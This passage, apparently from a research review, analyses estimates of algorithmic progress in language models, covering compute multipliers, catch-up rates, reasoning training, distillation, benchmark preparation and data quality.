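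Comparing models of similar size and age avoids most of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, for example, the multiplier is modest and the reference recipe is still in use, so developers could check the multiplier by training a model with that recipe. The multiplier becomes much less reliable when it spans a decade of progress or several orders of magnitude of compute.

### How far the small experiments reach

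The largest Transformers in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Training a model of that size on 40 tokens per parameter takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates the curves to about 65,000 times the compute of the largest run. Ho has called the extrapolation in an earlier version heroic and notes that the effect of scale might change with scale.

Even the 29-fold gap seems to involve some extrapolation. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need around 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the lower of the two loss levels. The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 20.5 million parameters and would have used about 10^17 FLOP. Up to that amount of compute, the fitted curves imply that the gap roughly doubles. A twofold widening is still evidence against a constant multiplier, but it is limited support for a 3,360-fold total.

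The total is also very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP at their measured values, and the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is well inside this range, so the reconstruction neither confirms nor contradicts it. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant.

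The LSTM's exponent is a likely source of error because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but made no comparable effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both but acknowledge that better settings might exist. In earlier work, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs in speech models, while other studies found that changing the architecture hardly affects the exponent.

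The study also stops at innovations from 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and most of post-training. Ho observes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. Improvements that help only at larger scale can't easily explain this, and he thinks better data are a more likely cause.

Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the compute slope between 2022 and 2025, but their regression does not rule out that algorithmic progress changes the slope. The largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found came with the Transformer in 2017, before that sample begins, and they too found nearly equal slopes among Transformers. The regression is also too imprecise to exclude another change of that size. The Transformer's exponent is 39% larger than the LSTM's, and raising Mertens and colleagues' first-period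 slope by 39% would add about 0.25, well inside their interval for the change. The comparison is loose because one study measures loss and the other measures benchmark scores.

### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues drew a similar distinction earlier, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at high compute. They put rotary position encodings and layer normalisation in the first group, and Transformers and mixture-of-experts designs in the second.

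For the Transformer, they use the results its inventors published in 2017. The best earlier model for English-to-French translation took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a small Transformer did as well or better with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A larger Transformer matched an ensemble of models with about a fiftieth of their compute. These ratios ignore differences in training data. Both are above the 7.9-fold gap measured at the smallest scale, and even the small Transformer took about 16 times as much compute as the largest run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

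Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Together, the compute-independent changes gave gains of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. These results fit their classification but don't show a benefit at large scale, because both models were too small to reach one.

Some gains may instead shrink as compute grows. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, the newest dataset multiplied effective compute by 12 and the newest recipe by 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered data help small models most, since large models can also learn from poorer text. Forethought cites research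 that reaches the same conclusion and finds that filtering eventually does more harm than good. If so, the multiplier for data falls with scale while the one for architecture rises, and their product could rise or fall.

Patel and Han found that the newest recipe and dataset together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains, another sign that improvements overlap. At the conventional rate of threefold a year, a small 2025 model's effective compute in 2019 terms would be 729 times its actual compute, about 49 times what the experiment supports. Part of the shortfall comes from what the experiment left out, including new tokenisers and synthetic data, and other benchmarks could give quite different numbers.

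At least one small-scale measurement is higher. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They attribute this to algorithmic progress. However, training time also falls when the same operations run faster on a chip, so it isn't directly comparable with a FLOP count.

### Measuring the multiplier at several scales

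Cunningham and colleagues regard the single-multiplier model as conclusively refuted. The experiments justify this for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but less clearly for the years since, which matter most for a fit to current models. As an extreme alternative, they consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only while A is below T. After that, further progress has no effect until developers use more compute. No conversion of the form C × g^years can represent this, because the value of an improvement depends on whether there is enough compute to exploit it.

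They also suggest that scale-dependence might arise partly because developers expect compute to keep growing. Developers who expect to have ten times the compute next year have good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. If compute stopped growing, developers might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, and the pattern of the past decade would be a poor guide to what they found.

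To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for estimates of efficiency at several scales. For example, a company could train an old recipe and a new one at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and publish the compute that each needed to reach the same capability. If the ratio is the same at every scale, the simple conversion would be justified. Otherwise, the measurements would supply a function to use instead. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 and for the compute used in post-training. Without those figures, a converted fit for recent models relies on uncertain values for both the multiplier and the training compute C.

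## How fast does the compute needed for a fixed capability fall?

The multipliers in the previous sections describe how much more efficient typical or leading training recipes become each year. A developer trying to match an existing model needs the catch-up rate, which is how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach that model's capability falls. It depends only on the model trained with the least compute at each capability level. Estimates for language models run from about 10-fold to 60-fold a year, well above most estimates of average efficiency growth. Much of the difference arises because the catch-up rate tracks a minimum instead of an average.

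Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months (about 1.7-fold a year). Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* points out that such a result depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. Early models can reach an easy level with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms seem to matter little, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to account for all the progress.

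### Drawing a line through the record lows

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, correcting a few entries, and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis uses only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

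For each capability level from 5 to 65 points, in steps of 5, Scher listed the models that score at least that high in order of release. The first model on the list counts as a record, and a later model counts only if it used less compute than every model before it on the list. A straight line through these records, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the catch-up rate for that level.

| Index level | Models at or above it | Record lows | First to last record | Yearly fall in compute |
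|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
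| 45 | 15 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |

The levels from 50 to 60 have only two records each, and the 65 level has one. Scher gave these levels zero weight and weighted the rest by judgement, based mostly on how many models set records. The weighted average slope is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60-fold. The median slope is equivalent to 16-fold a year.

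The 30,000-fold figure greatly raises the average. It comes from a line that falls about 300-fold in less than seven months, extrapolated to a full year. Without the 45 level, the average with the same weights is 25-fold. The median, 16-fold, is a better summary of these data because it barely depends on any one level.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, beat Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months with about an eleventh of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed fell at least 46-fold a year. But Scher picked the pair partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical models. The newer model also wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index. Scher found the two base models, which have no reasoning training, about equally capable, so reasoning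 doesn't account for the whole gain in efficiency.

### How much depends on single models?

One commenter on Scher's post argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for mediocre methods with enormous amounts of compute. A trend line that starts from such a model falls steeply once a more efficient model reaches the same level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came out about a week after Grok 3 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, reached the 45 level with roughly a tenth of the compute, though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week.

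Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the drop was large for removing only two data points, and attributed it to Grok 3 alone.

Scher also removed the record-setting models one at a time. Each removal can let other models onto the record line, so he recalculated the line each time. At eight of the nine weighted levels, no single removal brought the rate below about 8-fold a year. At the other, the 10 level, one removal cut the rate from 70-fold to 1.2-fold. Some removals raised the rate, and at the 40 level one raised it from 17-fold to nearly 17,000-fold. The finding that compute requirements fell quickly is therefore fairly robust, but the rate at any one level is not.

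Changing which models are included affects the summary figures less. With only "confident" compute estimates, the weighted average is 47-fold and the median 13-fold. With every model that has an estimate, the average is 55-fold and the median 70-fold. The median rises so much because the larger set includes Grok 4, the first model to reach the four highest levels, where the fitted rates reach the billions and beyond. Ho and colleagues warn about the same problem. Naively annualising GPT-5's fivefold saving over Grok 4, which was released a month earlier, would give 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

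Missing data can push the estimate either way. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute, but it has no usable compute estimate. Including it might have kept Grok 3 off the line and made the slope gentler. Including an efficient recent model whose compute is unknown would make the line steeper, and the commenter expected this case to be more common.

The earliest models cause a similar problem. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach each level from 5 to 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scores 8.3, but its compute is unknown. The line for level 5 therefore starts from a model that scores far above 5, so its starting compute is probably too high.

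Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their Rosetta Stone paper. They grouped models into bands of capability 0.3 units wide and tracked the record lows in training compute within each band. The estimated rates of decline ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Moving one band up by 0.1 units changed its rate from 300-fold to 10-fold a year. They considered this method unreliable and preferred to estimate the slope from model families. Scher fairly objects that the slope in their preferred method comes from just twelve models, but the rates estimated from record lows are still unstable.

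### Why a minimum falls faster than an average

The lowest compute on record for a given capability would fall even if recipes never improved, as long as developers differed in how well they train. Some models would reach the capability with much less compute than others, and as developers released more models, the chance would grow that one of them was unusually efficient. The record can't rise, because an inefficient model doesn't change it.

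The size of this effect depends on how much models vary in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues report a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude if the distribution is bell-shaped on a log scale. The next table shows how far the record would fall on average, relative to the first model to reach some level, if that model is typical and 20 models a year reach the level, counting the first.

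| | Models so far | Fall if average efficiency is constant | Fall if average efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | none | none |
| After 1 year | 20 | 15-fold | 28-fold |
| After 2 years | 40 | 23-fold | 90-fold |
| After 3 years | 60 | 29-fold | 280-fold |

With no algorithmic progress, the record falls 15-fold in the first year but only 1.5-fold in the second, because it is already so low that few models can beat it. When average efficiency triples each year, the record falls 28-fold in the first year, inside Scher's range of 16 to 60, and then about threefold in each later year. Extrapolating the first year's rate would predict a 22,000-fold fall after three years, about 80 times too much.

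Scher's results show a similar pattern. The three lines that run for more than two years fall 9-fold, 11-fold and 16-fold a year, while the six shorter ones fall 17-fold or more. In the example with threefold progress, the record falls about 8-fold a year over the first 28 months, not far below the long lines. The data are therefore consistent with average efficiency having grown much less than 16-fold a year. But the short lines also cover higher capabilities and later dates, where progress may really have been faster.

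Luck doesn't explain all the records for lowest compute. If efficiency had not changed and models came out in random order, the tenth model at a capability level would have a one-in-ten chance of setting a record, and the twentieth one in twenty. That would produce about 38 records across Scher's nine weighted levels, including the first model at each. Scher found 53. The levels share many models, so this isn't a formal test, but the excess suggests real progress. Newer models also tend to use more compute, which should have made records rarer.

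Errors in the compute estimates also lower the minimum, because a model whose compute is greatly underestimated looks like a breakthrough. Early versions of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, mostly because of mistaken database entries for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The record lines passed through these mistaken points, whereas an average would have diluted the errors.

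### Which models set the records

A distilled model can set a record with little compute of its own. Ho and colleagues exclude such models from their main estimate, but Scher includes them. Including them makes sense for measuring how fast a follower can catch up, since followers can learn from existing models, but the resulting rate depends on someone having already trained the larger model.

Benchmark tuning and test questions that leak into training data also give newer models an advantage. Scher accepts both as important limitations, and adds that the index contains many recent tests of a kind nobody was training for two years earlier. Some older models' scores are estimates of unclear origin. Restricting the data to models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis tested itself, leaves the median at 17-fold.

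Reasoning models reach higher scores partly by using more compute on each answer, which raises the question of whether that compute should count. Scher used their scores at the highest reasoning effort, because he considers reasoning training a better method and thinks the cost of answers rarely matters for catastrophic risks. One study that used language models to develop cyberattacks spent only about $24 per successful exploit. The commenter replied that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the total cost of a capability, as it used to be, and that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks that are currently worth paying for. Scher's treatment is right for estimating how much *training* compute a follower needs, but it would mislead anyone who wanted the total cost of matching an older model's work.

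The exchange ended with two forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached 65.9 points in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach 65 points with about a twentieth of that compute, or 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from a half to a two-hundredth of DeepSeek's compute. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth of DeepSeek's compute, but expected the index to overstate real catch-up. The deadline has passed, but a fair check needs scores from the version of the index that Scher used, and Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

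### Prices and the 2026 estimates

The cost of running models offers an indirect comparison. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after looking only at open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and removing the fall in hardware costs. By Scher's record-low method, the price per token falls much faster, by 37-fold to 82-fold a year, but newer models often use many more tokens per task. Scher treats the slower fall in running costs as weak evidence that catch-up in training is slower than 20-fold to 60-fold a year.

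Anson Ho wrote the February 2026 Epoch AI review that gave the 10-fold best guess mentioned earlier, and credits Scher with inspiring it. Ho suggests setting aside results like 30,000-fold and looking at the median across lines, but admits that having to do so weakens trust in the method. In a simple case study, Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and scored much higher on MMLU. Judging by how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the difference amounts to a 2-fold to 5-fold fall in required compute each year. Ho's 10-fold figure is a personal judgement that combines this kind of evidence with the faster estimates.

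Tadepalli (2026) gives a much lower figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models whether AI research could accelerate itself without more computing hardware. The paper pools four earlier estimates into a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. It gives half the weight to the fall in running costs from *The Price of Progress*, and a sixth each to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, a similar estimate for image classification, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' historical gain that doesn't depend on scale.

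That last component contributes only 1.09-fold a year, and leaving it out would raise the pooled rate to about 3-fold. Including it suits Tadepalli's purpose, since a developer with fixed compute can't benefit from improvements that help only as compute grows. But the pooled rate mostly describes the fall in compute needed to run AI researchers, so it doesn't contradict Scher's estimate, which is for the compute needed to train a model that matches an older one.

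### Which rate answers which question?

The next table compares the main estimates. Its last column shows whether the capability measure includes gains from post-training. Even when it does, the compute figures usually exclude most of the post-training compute.

| Source | Yearly factor | Period | Data | What it follows | Post-training gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | about 3 | 2012–2023 | Over 200 language models, loss | Average trend | No |
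| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | 2022–2025 | 809 models, MMLU-Pro | Progress shared by developers | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from all models | 3.5 | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | Most efficient recipes | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama slopes | 6 | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | Most capable models | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama slopes | 9 | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | Most efficient recipes | Yes |
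| Scher | 16–60 | 2023–2025 | Up to 80 models, Artificial Analysis index | Cheapest model at each level | Yes |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3 | 2024–2025 | Prices of open models | Compute to run a model | Yes |
| Epoch AI's 2026 review | 10 (2–50) | Recent years | Judgement from earlier studies | Overall training efficiency | Yes |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 2012–2025 | Four earlier estimates | Mostly compute to run a model | Partly |

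Several of these sources agree on about threefold a year, but some of them measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists three such figures: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the threefold from *The Price of Progress*. The Epoch AI figure describes pre-training, while the one from *The Price of Progress* describes running a finished model. These could easily improve at different speeds, so the agreement between the two figures doesn't confirm either one.

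An analyst correcting a pooled fit for the drift of typical models needs an average rate, such as the 3-fold or 3.5-fold rate in the first two rows. The 6-fold rate suits questions about the most capable models, such as how much of their improvement came from better recipes. The 9-fold rate suits questions about what the most efficient known recipes could achieve. Both the 6-fold and 9-fold rates follow record-setters, so they will tend to exceed the average.

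Scher's range is for how much less compute the most efficient follower will need to match an existing model. For the first year after a capability appears, 10-fold to 20-fold is a reasonable central guess, given Ho and colleagues' median of 10, Scher's median of 16 and Scher's overall judgement of 20 (80% range 2 to 200). The rate should be lower in later years, because the easiest reductions will already have been made. The rate also doesn't apply to an average developer, who in the invented example would still need about 15 times as much compute as the record-holder after a year without progress.

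## What else moves newer models off the old line?

In all of these estimates, algorithmic progress means any advantage newer models have at equal training compute. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of this advantage comes from better data, and Epoch AI concedes that the term "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer. The effect attributed to release date also includes gains from longer reasoning before an answer, uncounted compute and training aimed at the test. All of these put newer models above an old line, but only some would help a developer who trained the next model with ten times the compute.

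### Reasoning training and longer answers

Developers make a reasoning model by training an existing model further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they can check, and letting it write at length before it answers. This further training has been cheap. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, while leading companies often spend tens of millions of dollars on initial training.

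*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with staff of Google DeepMind, compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from it. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH Level 5, up from 50%, with what was likely less than 10% extra training compute. On a plot of scores against training compute, o1 would therefore sit almost directly above GPT-4o.

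Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, converted the gains from reasoning models into equivalent pre-training compute. They fitted an S-curve of score against pre-training compute to OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across other tests and a similar pair of Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

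The S-curve is itself a pooled fit, since OpenAI trained the GPT models over several years with improving recipes. If the curve is too steep, a given gain converts to too little compute, and Ho and Berg acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effect for this reason. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Equating a 29-point lead with 9 times the compute implies a slope of about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, but Denain's fit to the same benchmark rises by only 12. At that slope, o1's lead would be equivalent to about 260 times the compute. On the Rosetta Stone paper's scale, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, which is equivalent to about 21 times the compute at the average Llama slope. The estimate of about ten is reasonable only as an order of magnitude.

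Only part of the gain is algorithmic progress in the sense used here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers. They found a roughly even split, so each contributed about threefold if the total is tenfold. This assumes that 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking differs from 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, so the effect of any other upgrade would be included in the training share. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times as long. That part of the gain takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, but it appears as efficiency in a fit to training compute.

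An analyst can check for this by testing one model at several thinking budgets. If the newer model's lead shrinks when it must answer briefly, the lead comes from compute spent on answers. Comparing different kinds of test also helps, because reasoning barely improves scores on some. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were small on guessing where a photo was taken and on creative writing. A residual measured on competition mathematics will therefore exaggerate how far a reasoning model has moved off the old line in general.

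The upward jump should also take more compute to repeat. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal. After that, further reasoning training moves a model noticeably to the right on the plot as well as up.

### A breakpoint before the first reasoning models

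If reasoning models sped up progress, capability should have started rising faster when they arrived. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues looked for such a change among frontier models and found one in April 2024, when growth went from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units per year. But OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months later, on 12 September 2024.

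The method isn't very reliable. On average, it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and the 1.95-fold speed-up in the real data fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set. However, Epoch AI's later analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives nearly the same date for the bend, 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 index points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, all of it before o1-preview.

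The early date may come from the shape of the fit. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the breakpoint, so the fit can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a jump followed by faster growth, the best such fit will place the breakpoint before the jump. The 17 record-setting models in Epoch's data are consistent with this. Separate lines through the nine records before o1-mini and the eight from o1-mini onwards fit about as well as Epoch's bent line. The first line rises by 8.3 points a year and the second by 13.5, with a jump of nearly 5 points between them.

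Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the same reading with a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best, though WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically.

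So the April date is poor evidence against reasoning models as the cause, but that doesn't mean they explain everything. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, raised the record by 4 points in May 2024, although its score is uncertain enough that much of this could be noise. Epoch AI also notes that developers increased reinforcement learning and answer-time compute within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

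A time-indexed fit with a constant yearly trend spreads a jump over every year in the sample. This makes models from just before September 2024 look worse than they were, and it mixes two trends into one yearly rate. A separate intercept and trend for reasoning models would be better. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

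### Compute that nobody counted

Epoch AI's compute estimates, which most of these fits use, count a model's pre-training and post-training compute but not the compute its developer spends on other models that help train it. If developers use such help more now than they did for older models, newer models will score above the old line even if nobody has learned to use compute more efficiently.

Distillation is the clearest case. Producing a distilled model takes compute to train the student, to train the larger teacher, and to generate the teacher's predictions for the student to imitate. Epoch AI points out that a standard count includes only the student's training. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth.

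In an invented example, a teacher has 100 billion parameters and was trained with 10^25 FLOP. Its student has 10 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^10 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 3% of the teacher's training compute, the same share as in the DistilBERT example. The teacher also has to process those tokens to supply its predictions. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the student.

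Suppose the student scores as well as an ordinary model of the same date trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the student's residual at Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79.

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Apparent efficiency | Residual in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3 × 10^23 | 10 times normal | +0.79 |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 times normal | +0.29 |
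| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 times normal | +0.09 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 1.13 × 10^25 | 0.27 times normal | −0.45 |

Whether the student looks like an efficient use of compute depends on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. The second row suits a developer whose teacher already exists for other reasons, the third suits one who can spread the teacher's training compute over ten students, and the last suits one who would have to train the teacher from scratch for this student alone.

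Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote for training, raises the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's Phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Leaving out that compute makes a model look only 1.25 times as efficient as it is, or 0.08 logits better at the same slope. The compute used to train GPT-4o, which wrote much of the text, is a larger omission. Denain found that Phi-4 was among the models that scored higher than older ones with equal compute, and part of its lead may come from GPT-4o's training compute.

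Reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, also take compute to train and run. OpenAI researchers credited them with part of the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Standard estimates leave this compute out, and Epoch AI gives no figure for it, so the estimates are too low by an unknown amount.

No statistical test on scores and dates can reveal uncounted compute. An analyst can drop the models known to be distilled, as Ho and colleagues did, and see how much of the drift disappears. But this depends on what developers disclose, and even well-documented models can be hard to account for. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had built on the older V2.5. The usual figure for V3, about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, includes none of the compute used to train those earlier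 models.

### Practice for the test

A model can also move off the old line because its developer prepared it for the kind of question on the benchmark. Developers can do this without cheating, for example by mixing question-and-answer text into the pre-training data, or by choosing data sources based on how well models trained on them score on popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all such practices "training on the test task", as opposed to training on the test questions themselves.

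Their fit has the form

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where C is pre-training compute, c is the log compute below which models only guess, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is then the newer models' lead at equal compute, the 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K mentioned earlier.

They then gave all 56 models the same extra training and tested them again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to 0.5 points on both tests, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Compute also predicted the scores better than before.

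Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the settings of the extra training to check whether it simply favored older models. They also recreated the gap on purpose by training a copy of each older model on the tasks and leaving the original unchanged. The copies led the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Giving both groups the same extra training removed this lead too.

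A further experiment changed the format of the test questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had practically no lead in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed. When the researchers made the reverse change to MMLU, the lead shrank from 7 points to under 1. Memorised answers would have helped in either format, so the newer models had mostly become better at taking multiple-choice tests.

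Taken at face value, this implies almost no real progress between the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold yearly gain. Part of the explanation is that many newer models are small for their compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observe that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, with similar compute. By Hoffmann's constants, a model that small, trained on so much text, should do only as well as one with about half of Llama 2 70B's compute. The match therefore implies a roughly twofold gain in efficiency within nine months, which a plot against total compute doesn't show.

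The sample also ends before reasoning models, so it can't show how much of their lead comes from practice. Researchers can easily run the same check on those models by giving old and new models the same practice, or changing the format of the questions, and measuring the remaining gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar patterns on five more benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which Mertens and colleagues used for their estimates.

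### Better data

Better training data counts as algorithmic progress here, but it should be considered separately because data may not keep improving at the same pace as architectures or training methods.

The recipes in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* run from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025). The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the newest drew on crawls of the whole web, with a trained filter to pick out useful text. Over those six years, the gain from data was 12-fold, or 1.51-fold a year, and the gain from recipes was 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year.

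The conclusion that the gain came mostly from data is less secure than these numbers suggest. Together, the newest recipe and dataset gave only about a 15-fold gain. If both separate gains are measured from the same 2019 baseline, then adding the recipe first means the recipe contributes 3.7-fold and the data about 4-fold. Adding the data first leaves only 1.25-fold for the recipe. Data contributes more in either order, but its lead is small when the recipe is added first and very large when the data is.

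Some of the gain from better data may come from training on the test task. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and the newest dataset came from a filter trained to predict which text improves a model's performance. By Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' standard, selecting data by its effect on benchmarks is a form of training on the test task. It also fits this explanation that the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-based dataset. Patel and Han explain that much of the Pile's content may not help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

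The apparent benefit of better training data also depends on how capability is measured. Training on better text can raise a model's benchmark score, but it lowers loss on a fixed collection of text, the measure in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, mainly when the training text resembles that collection. Even when fits to the two measures give the same yearly rate of progress, better data may therefore account for a different share of it in each.

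There is evidence of substantial gains without better data. METR (2026) studied a public contest in which entrants use the same text to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Training became 31 times as fast between May 2024 and March 2026. Ideas imported from existing research account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and new ones for 1.6. This is a gain in speed, like the falling time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, so it doesn't convert directly into an efficiency multiplier.

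Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on recipes mattered little. They think it mainly helped by keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that can't be seen in an experiment with at most 10^19 FLOP. Beren also conceded in 2025 that factors other than data had begun to contribute more, citing reinforcement learning, new architectures at DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters.

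The direct way to separate the effect of new data from that of a new recipe is to train an old recipe on new data and a new recipe on old data, at more than one scale. The answer matters for extrapolation because most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a selection from a fixed stock only so far. They did not test synthetic or newly collected data, which could extend the stock.

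### Missing compute figures

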